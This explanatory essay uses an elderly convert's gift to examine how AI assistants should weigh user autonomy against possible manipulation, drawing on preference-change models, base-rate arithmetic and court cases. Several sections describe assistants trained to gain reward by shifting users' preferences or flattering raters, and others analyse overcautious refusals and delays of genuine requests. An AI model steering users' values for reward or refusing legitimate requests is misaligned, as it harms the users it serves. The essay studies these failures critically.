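If the assistant does whatever Ruth asks today, it serves her well when she herself wants the roof mended. But a manipulative partner can use it too, just by getting Ruth to give the instruction. A bank clerk might have asked her what the money was for, while this assistant would simply comply.

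An assistant can also hold someone back without refusing anything. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, simulated assistants that gradually learn their users' values and influence those values in conversation. Write V for the user's values and M for the assistant's estimate of them. At each step the estimate moves part of the way towards the user:

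M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

The learning rate λ is 0.1 by default. If Ruth's values changed suddenly and then stayed the same, the estimate would take seven steps to get halfway to her new values and 22 to get nine-tenths of the way. Meanwhile, the assistant's conversation pulls her values towards the outdated estimate by α(M − V), where α is the strength of its influence.

Users in the simulation also adapt to their surroundings, at a rate w. When the surroundings change at a steady speed, users lag behind by that speed times (α + λ)/(λw), where α is the strength of the assistant's influence. With the default settings (α = 0.1, w = 0.05), the multiplier is 40, compared with 20 for someone whose assistant has no influence. At α = 0.4 it is 100. After a large, sudden change, users with weak assistants recovered quickly, but those with strong ones (α = 0.5) did not. They also kept using their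 assistants heavily, because they and their assistants still agreed.

An AI system might pull Ruth back toward her old values by suggesting the concerts she used to attend with her husband and describing the church as a phase. No single suggestion would override her, but hundreds might keep her from changing.

The simulation included no real people, and its equations assume the backward pull, so it can't show that actual assistants have this effect. Its assistants carried out every individual request, so it didn't test the effect of refusals. Tomašev and colleagues found that faster learning reduces the harm, but their simulation didn't include manipulators. If Ruth's partner were manipulating her, an assistant that quickly adopted whatever she seemed to want would also quickly adopt what her partner wanted.

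### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of the problem. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a reward function scores the result. In the standard version, the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change, and let the system's own actions affect how. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

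M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as how much money Ruth has and whether the roof leaks.
- Θ is the set of states of mind from which she might judge things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each one is a θ.
- A is the set of actions open to the assistant, such as paying, asking a question or doing nothing.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) gives the probability of each next state of the world and of Ruth's mind, given the present ones and the assistant's action.
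- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score that Ruth would give a step if her state of mind were θ.

Suppose Ruth spent her marriage thinking churches were a waste of money, and call that state of mind θ_old. She would have scored the $40,000 gift at −10 then, but she scores it at +10 in her present state of mind, θ_new. Not paying scores 0 in both. L. A. Paul found this conflict in transformative experiences. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best by every set of preferences, as happens here.

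More data about Ruth wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant has full information about every possible reward function and how its actions would change them, and the conflict remains. They also show that the mathematics may not determine which preferences should count. In their main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he objects to beforehand and approves of afterwards. They then attach a different story to the same numbers, in which the influence can seem desirable. Ruth's case is similar, because θ_old, θ_new and the scores could be identical in both of her histories.

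The model also needs a definition of influence. Carroll and colleagues define it by comparing how a person's preferences change under the system with how they would have changed if the system had done nothing, which they call the preferences' natural evolution. This makes sense if the AI system is the suspected manipulator, but in Ruth's case the suspect is her partner, and whatever he does to her without the assistant's help counts as natural.

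### Whose preferences should count?

An assistant that follows Ruth's earlier preferences adds up the scores she would have given at the start, ΣR_{θ_0}. If it began working for her during her marriage, it refuses the gift. It may also try to talk her out of her faith, since her new life would score badly under her earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

The result depends on when the user started using the assistant. If Ruth installed it after her conversion, the same rule makes it pay for the roof, and resist if she later loses her faith again. If her partner set it up after pressuring her for a year, it would protect the preferences he had given her.

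An assistant that follows someone's earlier preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates every day −10. Similarly, if Ruth had been lonely and decided to live under the pastor's direction, such an assistant might keep encouraging her to do so after she had come to dread it.

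Following current preferences means scoring each step by what she wants at that moment and adding up the scores, ΣR_{θ_t}. The assistant then pays in both histories. An assistant trained to maximise this total over a long period can also raise it by changing what she wants, which is a less obvious problem. In the conspiracy example, Bob scores the first conspiracy video at −100 and each later one at +100, so converting him yields a net gain from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where one irreversible change of preferences is possible. If the new preferences allow a higher average score than any achievable under the old ones, then over a long enough period the best strategy always includes changing the person.

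This incentive could also work against a genuine conversion. Suppose the assistant earns 6 points a month from Ruth as a churchgoer, but could earn 8 if she went back to the cruises and concerts that it is good at booking. Turning her against the church would take one month, in which the assistant would earn −14 points. Over H months, steering her earns 8H − 22 points and leaving her alone earns 6H, so steering earns more if H is at least 12. Training can therefore favour steering her even if nobody dislikes her religion.

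Following later preferences means judging the whole period by what the user thinks at the end, ΣR_{θ_H}. People often understand a decision better in hindsight, but this rule ignores any objections she had along the way, so the assistant can score higher by changing her preferences until she approves of what it did. Carroll and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, resembles this rule because people rate answers after reading them, so a chatbot can earn a better rating by flattering or persuading the rater.

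Carroll and colleagues compare these three rules with five others. The table applies all eight to Ruth, assuming the assistant started work before her conversion.

| Rule | Preferences that count | Ruth's request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Refuses | Lock-in |
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Pays | Rewards changing what she wants |
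| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Pays if she will approve afterwards | Rewards almost any influence that wins approval |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | Pays if she would have converted anyway | Counts her partner's pressure as natural |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how they develop | May do nothing | Often allows only inaction |
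| Myopic | Those she has now, for the next step only | Pays | Ignores later costs, and can still influence her |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on who chooses | Her son and her pastor would choose differently |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences she could come to have | Does nothing | Any one of them can veto an action |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every one of these rules either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The cautious rules are an especially poor fit for Ruth. One of them, their own ParetoUD, permits an action only if no reachable state of mind would score it below doing nothing. It then chooses among the permitted actions so that none of her possible selves could do better without another doing worse. Ruth's old self scores the gift at −10 and inaction at 0, so the assistant may not pay. The rule would block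 almost any gift by a convert whose former self would have objected.

If an assistant controls someone's payments and does nothing after she asks it to pay, it is refusing her request, even though doing nothing looks neutral in the model. If her values have genuinely changed, this caution produces a false positive, in which the assistant mistakes the change for manipulation.

The constrained rule has the opposite fault when Ruth's partner is pressuring her. An independent adviser might help her recognize the pressure and change her mind about the gift. That would alter how her preferences were going to develop, so the rule would forbid the assistant to suggest an adviser.

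Tomašev and colleagues mention a compromise proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, which is to weight a person's past, present and expected future values and add them up. If the gift scores −10 on Ruth's past values and +10 on her present and future ones, the assistant should pay whenever the past values get less than half the weight. That seems fairer to a convert than following only her old values. But the sum is the same if her partner produced the new values, so it doesn't help the assistant detect his influence.

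### A change of mind or a bad day

Real assistants don't know θ and have to estimate it from what people do. People's choices vary even when nobody is manipulating them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found such variation in people's decisions about who should receive a kidney.

In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how many years they would gain and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details in a different order each time. The researchers recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which took up to two weeks.

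On average, participants changed their answers to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between a person's models was weakly correlated with the time between sessions (−0.12), with slightly less agreement when the sessions were further apart.

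If Ruth made twenty comparable moral choices a month, these rates would mean that between one and four differed from her usual answer. An assistant that treated each of them as a sign of manipulation would raise false alarms every month, so a single out-of-character choice is weak evidence of manipulation. The comparison with Ruth's gift is loose, though, because participants made quick choices about strangers, while she has been thinking about the roof since the winter.

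The study also suggests that an assistant is likely to raise such alarms most often about people whose preferences are changing, whatever the reason for the change. The researchers divided participants at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated pairs, and how similar their statistical models were from session to session. AI models trained on one person's choices had an error rate up to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures than for the 147 in the more stable half on both. Errors for the less stable group also tended to increase with time after training.

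Participants' choices alone didn't show why some of them came to rely more on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired, in which case an assistant should perhaps ignore their later answers, or they may have worked out what they really thought, in which case it should prefer those answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. That supports asking Ruth why she wants to give the money, although someone could have coached her on what to say.

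The study lasted days rather than years, and its participants were not going through bereavement or religious conversion. It shows that ordinary inconsistency can look like a change of values, but it does not show how often values really change in old age.

### Proposals for telling legitimate change from illegitimate

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems must avoid both causing people's values to change illegitimately and preventing them from changing legitimately. By this standard, an assistant would wrong Ruth if it talked her into the church or kept her out of it. Avoiding both wrongs is a better aim than minimising influence, because a refusal can also shape what someone becomes.

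Defining legitimacy is the harder task. One proposal is to judge a change by how far the person directed it herself, and whether she could have slowed, stopped or reversed it along the way. In the first version of Ruth's history, she could have stopped going to the church lunches at any time, whereas in the second, the pressure has continued even though she said no.

A late conversion can meet one half of this test and not the other. Many converts don't feel that they directed anything. They went to a funeral, or sat in an empty church, and found that they believed. If people had to steer a change for it to be legitimate, some of the most sincere conversions wouldn't count. The freedom to leave seems more important. An assistant could ask, without judging Ruth's beliefs, whether anyone would punish her for missing a Sunday, seeing a friend who thinks the church is silly, or giving less than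 the pastor hoped. Even this test will miss the manipulation of a woman who is formally free to leave but whose partner has persuaded her that she would be lost without him.

Franklin and colleagues look instead to people's own views about how they change. They distinguish meta-preferences, which are much like Frankfurt's second-order desires, from preference-change preferences, which concern how a person comes to have a preference. Someone may not mind becoming religious but strongly object to being frightened into it by a salesman.

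At 75, Ruth could have told her assistant, "I may change my mind about anything, but check that nobody is rushing me." This would protect her without tying her to her old values. An instruction never to let her become religious would give her former self a veto over her faith. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, which is another reason against such a veto.

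Even a person's preference about how she forms her beliefs can change. Before her conversion, Ruth might have wanted to reach every belief by calm argument. Afterwards, she may think that surrender was the right way to find God. Franklin and colleagues accept that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, so an assistant can't simply discount what Ruth decides in such moments.

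They also report an argument that changing people's preferences by subliminal means is wrong because people then can't correctly understand why they have those preferences. This is a good objection to hidden advertising but a poor test for converts in general, since Ruth may say that God called her. To judge whether she had understood the cause correctly, the assistant would have to decide whether God had called her, which is the kind of question the judges in *Katz* wanted to keep courts out of.

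Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond directly to Carroll and colleagues. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and argue that influence is normal and unavoidable, so developers should limit it rather than try to eliminate it. They propose five constraints on what an AI system may do while it tries to improve someone's life:

1. It should keep conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values within a limit.
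2. She should still broadly endorse what happened when she looks back at the end.
3. It should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with what would have happened under some baseline.
4. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
5. The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The limit on inner conflict could work against converts. Someone halfway through a change of faith may still want her Sundays free while feeling she ought to be in church, and an assistant could reduce that conflict by discouraging either the wish or the feeling of duty. Later endorsement has the same weakness as Frankfurt's test, since a persistent manipulator can obtain it.

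Kanwal and Tran limit an AI system's influence by comparing the person's expected preferences under the system, at each time t, with those under the baseline. They cap both the difference at any one step (δ_max) and the total over time (B). The cap applies to what the AI system does, so Ruth may convert as suddenly as she likes. It would also restrain an assistant that kept trying to argue her out of converting. But it places no limit on her partner, and if the baseline is Ruth's life without the assistant, the baseline already includes his pressure.

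The constraint on factual beliefs is the most promising for the case where Ruth's partner presses her. It applies to factual errors but not to moral disagreements. The assistant could check whether the new hall is for sale and whether the offer ends on Friday, and tell Ruth what it finds, without taking a view on her religion. The constraint would not help if everything her partner said were true.

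Reversible steps keep more of Ruth's options open. A will can wait for a second meeting with a lawyer, and she can change it later, but she may never get the $40,000 back. However, at 81 she also loses options by waiting, and the church hall is leaking now.

Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure these quantities, where to set the limits and which baseline to use, so two developers could adopt all five constraints and still treat Ruth in opposite ways. Their proposal does address part of the problem that Carroll and colleagues raised, by offering an option between unrestricted influence and doing nothing.

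Some researchers would train assistants to meet the standards of a good human assistant rather than to target preferences. Such an assistant would admit that it might be wrong about what Ruth wants, help her think through hard choices and leave room for her values to grow, without manipulating her. Carroll and colleagues offer some support for this approach by noting that people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of changing selves.

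This standard fits a late conversion better than any single formula, because a good secretary can be loyal to an employer who has changed. But developers would have to teach it through people's judgments of good assistance. In the experiments on the true self, liberals and conservatives saw different changes as authentic. If the people who rate an assistant's answers share a dislike of small churches, they may reward it for questioning Ruth's gift and for sending the same sum to cancer research without objection.

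### Developers' rules and how to test them

The largest developers publish documents describing how their assistants should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

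According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, part of the Spec explains how models should balance the user's autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse. Ruth's request involves both. To balance them, an assistant needs to know how strong the signs of pressure must be to outweigh her instruction.

OpenAI also intended that version to list every reason its models should refuse a request. A complete list could protect converts. If a developer kept to it, an assistant could not refuse Ruth merely because her request was out of character, unless the list included that reason. The list would do less to limit milder responses, such as repeated warnings, which can also discourage someone from acting on a genuine change.

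Written rules don't show what a trained assistant will do, so developers also need to test it. Neither Keswani and colleagues' survey nor Tomašev and colleagues' simulation measured how often an assistant mistakes a genuine change for manipulation, or the reverse.

A test that contained only scams and coerced gifts would measure how often an assistant misses manipulation, but not how often it mistakes a genuine change of values for manipulation. An assistant that objected to every transfer would get a perfect score. Suppose one assistant objects to 95 of 100 coerced gifts and 60 of 100 genuine ones, while another objects to 80 of the coerced gifts and 10 of the genuine ones. The first would score higher on this test, but many older people would be better off with the second.

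A fair test would therefore use matched pairs like Ruth's two histories, with the same bank statements, calendar and opening request. It would also vary the cause, with some people joining a church and others leaving one under the same pressure. Testers should count questions, delays and refusals separately, because asking Ruth about the roof interferes with her much less than blocking the payment.

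If both histories in a matched pair open with the same facts, an assistant that decides on those facts alone will object equally often in each. If it objects to 80% of the coerced gifts, it will also object to 80% of the genuine ones. To do better, it has to find out more, so the test must let it ask questions and have a simulated Ruth answer them. In some of the coerced cases, her partner should be sitting beside her, and in a few he should be the one typing.

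## Weighing a wrongful override against a missed manipulation

Even an assistant that questions Ruth well will often remain unsure, and must then decide how much suspicion justifies a delay or a refusal. Nobody has measured most of the quantities it would need, so the inputs below are illustrative except where a named study supplies them.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose 1,000 people of Ruth's age each ask an assistant for something out of character, and 50 of them have been manipulated, a base rate of 5%. The assistant has a test that flags 80% of the manipulated requests (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of the genuine ones (its specificity).

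The test flags 40 of the 50 manipulated requests and 190 of the 950 genuine ones. Only 40 of the 230 flags are right, so a flagged request has a 17% chance of being manipulated. This figure, called the test's positive predictive value, depends heavily on the base rate, as the table shows for the same test and 1,000 people.

| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Chance of manipulation after a flag | Chance after a clear result |
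|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 3% |
| 30% | 240 | 140 | 63% | 10% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. At a base rate of 5%, the odds of manipulation are 1 to 19. A flag is four times as common among manipulated requests as among genuine ones (80% against 20%), so it multiplies the odds by four. The odds are then 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4 in 23, or about 17%.

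The six-question fraud scale had a similar problem in real data. Leguizamon and colleagues found that 6.25% of their sample later reported fraud, compared with 13% of people with high scores. Among people with lower scores, 97% reported no fraud, only slightly more than the 94% in the whole sample.

### Which base rate applies to Ruth

The lowest common estimate of yearly financial exploitation, about 5%, is a poor starting point for judging Ruth's request because it describes all older people, most of whom make no such request in a given year.

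In a hypothetical group of 10,000 older people, 100 make a large, unusual gift in one year because someone pressures them, and another 900 make such a gift freely. The yearly rate of manipulation is 1%, but the base rate among people making these gifts is 10%. If only 100 people had made such a gift freely, the base rate would be 50%, and the yearly rate would still be 1%. Researchers can't tell which base rate is closer to the truth because nobody has counted how many people freely do what Ruth is doing.

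The yearly rate can also be too high because it includes thefts in which the victim asks for nothing, such as a nephew forging a cheque. An assistant judging Ruth's own request should leave those cases out.

So the right base rate for Ruth is unknown, and could be well above or below 5%. If someone measured it among older people with a new partner and a large gift, the assistant could not treat Ruth's partner and gift as further evidence, because the base rate would already account for them.

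### Markers that arrive together

Suppose three markers are each three times as common among manipulated people as among others. If they are independent within each group, finding all three multiplies the odds of manipulation by 27, which raises a 5% chance to 59%. If the second and third add no information beyond the first, the odds only triple, and the chance rises to 14%.

As an example of the second case, suppose 10% of people whose changes are genuine join a new church, compared with 30% of manipulated people, and everyone who joins also finds a partner there and quarrels with a child about it. Each marker is then three times as common among manipulated people, but so is the combination of all three. Once someone knows about the church, the partner and the quarrel add no further evidence of manipulation.

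Real markers probably lie in between. If the partner multiplied the odds by 1.5 once the church was known, and the quarrel multiplied them by another 1.2, the chance would be 22%. An assistant would need to know how much more common new partners are among manipulated converts than among genuine ones. No study has measured this, and conversions, new partners and family quarrels often occur together for innocent reasons.

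Linked markers can also be stronger together than separately, for example if manipulators usually drive away relatives before asking for money.

People's suspicions can be linked too. If Ruth's son is worried about her partner and phones her neighbour and a bank clerk, who then become worried as well, their three suspicions count as only one warning.

### How much suspicion an act needs

Let p be the chance that someone has manipulated Ruth. Compared with simply doing what she asks, intervening brings a benefit b if she is a victim and does harm c if her wish is genuine. The average gain from intervening is

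pb − (1 − p)c

which is positive when

p > c/(b + c)

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out this kind of rule for doctors who must choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The two formulas are the same if b replaces B and c replaces H.

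If wrongly refusing Ruth's gift does a harm of 1, stopping a manipulated gift might be worth 4, because the loss could be permanent. Refusal is then justified only if the probability of manipulation is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. Delaying the gift a few days for a private conversation does much less harm to a genuine giver, perhaps 0.1. It also protects fewer victims, since some will repeat the request afterwards, so its benefit might be 2. The threshold for a delay is therefore 0.1/2.1, or about 5%. A 17% probability of manipulation would justify a delay but not a refusal.

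That 20% threshold compares refusing only with paying at once. If a delay is also possible, refusing has to be better than delaying too. Refusing gains 5p − 1 on average and delaying gains 2.1p − 0.1, so refusing is the best choice only when p is above 31%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) also has two thresholds, with further testing as the best course between them.

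These results are sensitive to the inputs. If the base rate were 6% instead of 5%, a flagged case would have a 20.3% chance of being manipulation, just enough to justify refusal if no delay were possible. Nobody knows the base rate that precisely, so a developer shouldn't let refusals depend on such a narrow margin.

The delay threshold is slightly below the 5% base rate, so an assistant without a test would do best to delay all 1,000 payments, though this would gain only 5 units in total. Delaying only the 230 flagged payments gains 61 units, while refusing all 230 loses 30. On these assumptions, the test is most useful for identifying the 770 payments that can go through at once.

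A second check during the delay can also help. Suppose an adviser who hasn't seen the first result talks to each flagged person alone, and is also right 80% of the time. The adviser would still suspect 32 of the 40 victims but only 38 of the 190 genuine givers. The chance of manipulation in this smaller group is 46%, high enough to justify refusal. But the second check adds less if the test and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes, as they would if Ruth's partner had persuaded her so thoroughly that she fooled both.

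Psychiatrists who assess violence have also moved towards graded judgments. Steadman (2000), in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, describes a shift from asking whether a patient is dangerous to estimating the probability of violence and choosing how closely to supervise the patient. In one study of 939 patients, the researchers tried to identify only those at clearly high or low risk, and left about a quarter unclassified. Within 20 weeks, an average of 5% of patients in the low-risk groups became violent, compared with 45% in the high-risk groups, so most high-risk patients did not become violent.

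### Whose values set the numbers

Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how strongly the patient minds the harms of treatment. Ruth should be able to set a similar weight, c. If she would hate being wrongly stopped, c might be 3, and her assistant would refuse only if it put the probability of manipulation at 43% or more. A woman who had already lost money to a swindler might set c at 0.5 and want her assistant to refuse at 11%.

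An assistant could ask her about this when no payment is pending. Her answer wouldn't settle everything, because what she said at 75 may be out of date by 81, and a new answer at 81 may reflect her partner's wishes rather than her own.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability of a disease and again in the harm it does. California's 2014 definition of undue influence makes this mistake easy because it includes an unfair result. Someone who thinks $40,000 is far too much for a church roof may raise p because the gift seems unfair, then raise b for the same reason. The assistant should estimate p from what the partner did and how Ruth decided, and consider the size of the loss separately.

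### Wills, transfers, marriages and family breaks

The same suspicion can justify different responses to different requests. The table keeps the harm of wrongly refusing the $40,000 gift at 1.

| Ruth's request | Refusal: harm, benefit | Suspicion needed | Milder step: harm, benefit | Suspicion needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new will, while she is healthy | 1, 1 | 50% | A second meeting alone with the lawyer: 0.05, 0.5 | 9% |
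| The $40,000 transfer | 1, 4 | 20% | A few days' delay and a private talk: 0.1, 2 | 5% |
| Help with arranging a wedding | 4, 4 | 50% | An offer to book separate legal advice: 0.1, 1.5 | 6% |
| Blocking her son's calls and messages | 3, 3 | 50% | Blocking them but storing the messages: 0.05, 1.5 | 3% |

Refusing a will requires more suspicion than refusing the transfer, even if the will gives away ten times as much, because Ruth can revoke the will as long as she is healthy and controls her affairs.

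A marriage is hard to undo and gives Ruth's partner a claim on her property. But the assistant can't really prevent it, since she can book a register office herself, and refusing to help would insult her over a very personal decision. Separate legal advice would protect her money without requiring the assistant to decide whether the couple are in love.

Breaking with her son removes someone who might notice manipulation, so missing it here makes later manipulation more likely. But an assistant that kept putting his calls through would force her to listen to a man who had demanded her bank passwords. Storing his messages out of sight respects her decision and lets her read them if she changes her mind.

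### When delay does serious harm

Herrmann and colleagues list a will signed on a deathbed as a marker of undue influence. A dying person also has the most to lose from a delay, because she may die before it ends.

Hazel Charlton was almost 90 when her partner of twenty years died in January 2006. Her step-granddaughter, Lorraine Feltham, suggested that she move to a nursing home near Feltham's own house. Eleven days after the death, Charlton sent word through Feltham that she wanted a new will leaving Feltham most of her estate. None of her earlier wills had mentioned Feltham. The Law Gazette reports that two beneficiaries of the existing will told Charlton's solicitor that she had dementia, and that Charlton phoned him several times, worried that Feltham was after her money.

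The solicitor asked a doctor to assess Charlton. WTLR's *Feltham v Bouskell* (2013) reports that the doctor saw her on 3 February and found her strong-willed and able to decide, but didn't write his report until 27 February. The solicitor never chased him for it. The solicitor also spoke to Charlton by phone in mid-February and had three chances to ask about the will, but he had decided to do nothing unless she raised it. In March she lost patience and had Feltham prepare a will from a website. She signed it on 24 March and died on 1 April.

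Two people who stood to gain from the old will challenged the homemade one, and Feltham paid them £325,000 each to settle. She then sued the solicitor's firm for negligence and recovered that money and her legal costs. The judge accepted that the solicitor had been trying to protect his client, but found that he had seen only part of the situation and had misunderstood it, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Lorraine Studholm Feltham v Freer Bouskell* (2013). Whether the change was a good idea "was not a decision for him to take". The solicitor should have chased the report after about ten days, then visited Charlton to discuss what she wanted.

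The judge did not rule on undue influence because the case was about capacity and negligence, and Charlton's own worries about Feltham leave some room for doubt. The judgment still seems right, because the solicitor could have asked Charlton about those worries and didn't. The markers were also linked, since the bereavement was the death of Charlton's partner, which also explains the move, Feltham's sudden importance and the need to replace a will that had named the partner.

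If a person dies during a delay, the delay has the same effect as a refusal. If Ruth were dying and had an even chance of surviving the delay, its average harm to a genuine choice would be about 0.5, half that of refusing outright. If its benefit in a manipulated case were 1.5, the delay would be justified only at a 25% suspicion of manipulation, so 17% would no longer be enough. Courts can also strike down a manipulated will after a death, but Ruth can't sign a new will once she has died.

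The better response near death is to make the same checks faster. An assistant could arrange for a doctor and an independent lawyer to see her alone that day, and make sure the lawyer records her reasons. The law firm Kingsley Napley describes another case, in which a solicitor cancelled an appointment with an elderly hospital patient about her will. The court found him negligent because he should have made sure that the delay would not harm the patient and that she agreed to it.

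### The case for intervening more

A benefit of 4 may be much too low, since the $40,000 could be the first of several payments. FINRA told the Securities and Exchange Commission that losses are often irreversible and can be catastrophic for older people living on their savings, who have less time to recover than younger investors. According to InvestmentNews, FINRA cited an estimate that fraud cost older Americans about $81.5 billion in 2024, after allowing for unreported cases.

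If stopping manipulation were worth 9, and a delay still achieved half of that, refusal would be better than a delay at any suspicion above 16.7%, so the same 17% flag would justify overriding Ruth. Someone who cares about autonomy can still reach this conclusion if they expect manipulators to go on to take everything.

Victims of manipulation are less likely to complain than people whose assistants wrongly block their payments, and investigators can take a long time to find out what happened. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, supported FINRA's plan for longer holds and wanted firms to be able to extend them by 45 business days at a time instead of 30.

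But a longer hold does more harm. If the harm to Ruth is 0.6 after seven months without her money, instead of 0.1, and the benefit stays at 2, the threshold rises from 5% to 23%. A firm that holds her money that long should have found new evidence against her partner.

### The case for intervening less

An assistant that wrongly refuses Ruth also treats her as someone whose word isn't enough. One polite question may hardly bother her, but when she is asked a fifth one about the same church, she can tell that nobody believed her first four answers.

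If a test wrongly flags 20% of genuine requests and its mistakes are independent, someone who makes five genuine requests has a 67% chance of being flagged at least once. But if the flags come from lasting facts, such as Ruth's widowhood and new partner, the mistakes aren't independent, and a fifth of genuine users could be flagged every time while the rest never are. Ruth might respond to the flags by paying in cash, and her assistant would then have no information about her next payment, even if someone had pressured her into it.

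Scale makes these errors more serious. Suppose ten million older people each make one unusual request a year, with the same 5% base rate and the same test. The assistants would correctly flag 400,000 requests and wrongly flag 1.9 million. Even if they flagged only 1% of genuine requests, 95,000 would be wrongly flagged. A customer who meets a prejudiced bank clerk can try another branch, but if millions of assistants run on one model that is biased against small churches, members of those churches will face the same bias from every one of those assistants.

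These objections are strongest against refusals and repeated questioning. They are weaker against one well-timed question before a large transfer, because the question does little harm even if millions of people have to answer it. Large losses are a good reason to ask that question early. By the same arithmetic, they justify refusing at 17% only if the loss that a delay would not prevent is more than about four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The assistant should have some evidence of that in the particular case.

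### Why mistaken overrides stay hidden

Experience may not correct an assistant that overrides people too often. To prove it wrong, Ruth would have to show what would have happened if it had sent the money. Because it didn't, she can't point to a mended roof or to a partner who stayed kind after the gift. Her son can suspect her partner whatever he does, saying that he only wanted the money if he leaves, or that he is waiting for another chance if he stays.

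Suppose the assistant refuses all 230 flagged requests, and its developer counts each refusal as correct unless the user gets it reversed. If one in ten of the 190 genuine givers gets a refusal reversed, the developer learns of 19 mistakes. It then records 211 of the 230 refusals (92%) as correct, although only 40 (17%) were.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it as a graduate student while advising a company that made small loans. The company learned whether an applicant would repay only if loan officers approved the application, so it could see the mistaken approvals, which cost it money, but not the mistaken refusals, which mostly hurt the applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a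 judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't find out whether the defendant would have come to court.

Ruth's case is harder still, because even paying the $40,000 wouldn't reveal whether the gift was her own choice. Some missed manipulations end with an empty account and a furious family, but a mistaken refusal leaves the money in the bank, so it is less likely to be noticed. A developer who learns mainly from visible disasters will tend to make its assistants stricter, even if most of their refusals are already wrong.

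A court ruling once exposed an error rate of this kind. New York was holding 967 patients in maximum-security hospitals run by its prison service, and two psychiatrists had certified each of them as mentally ill and dangerous. After the Supreme Court decided *Baxstrom v. Herold* in 1966, the state had to move them to ordinary psychiatric hospitals, and many later returned to the community. Steadman and his colleagues followed the patients and found that about four in five were not assaultive.

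Critics contested that conclusion, and supervision in the ordinary hospitals may have prevented some assaults. But without the ruling, most of the patients could not have shown that they could live safely under less security. Steadman (1980), in *Right Not To Be a False Positive*, notes that most of the evidence on the accuracy of such predictions came from patients released against psychiatric advice.

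Developers could look for these mistakes. D'Amour describes a method in which some human decision-makers, chosen at random, get an AI system's advice, and their results are compared with those of unaided colleagues. The comparison can show which group makes better decisions, even though nobody sees what would have happened if the refused applicants had been accepted. It can't exactly measure how well the AI system would do alone, because the humans turned down some applicants the system would accept.

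A similar trial could compare immediate payment with a short delay when the estimated chance of manipulation is close to 5%. The two options are about equally good at that point, so assigning users at random would do them little harm, provided they had agreed to it beforehand. Interviewers could speak to each participant alone a year later, although some victims would still defend the person who had pressured them. A developer could also send a random sample of outright refusals to independent advisers with the power to release the money. Some people could then carry out their wishes in time, without having to win an appeal first.
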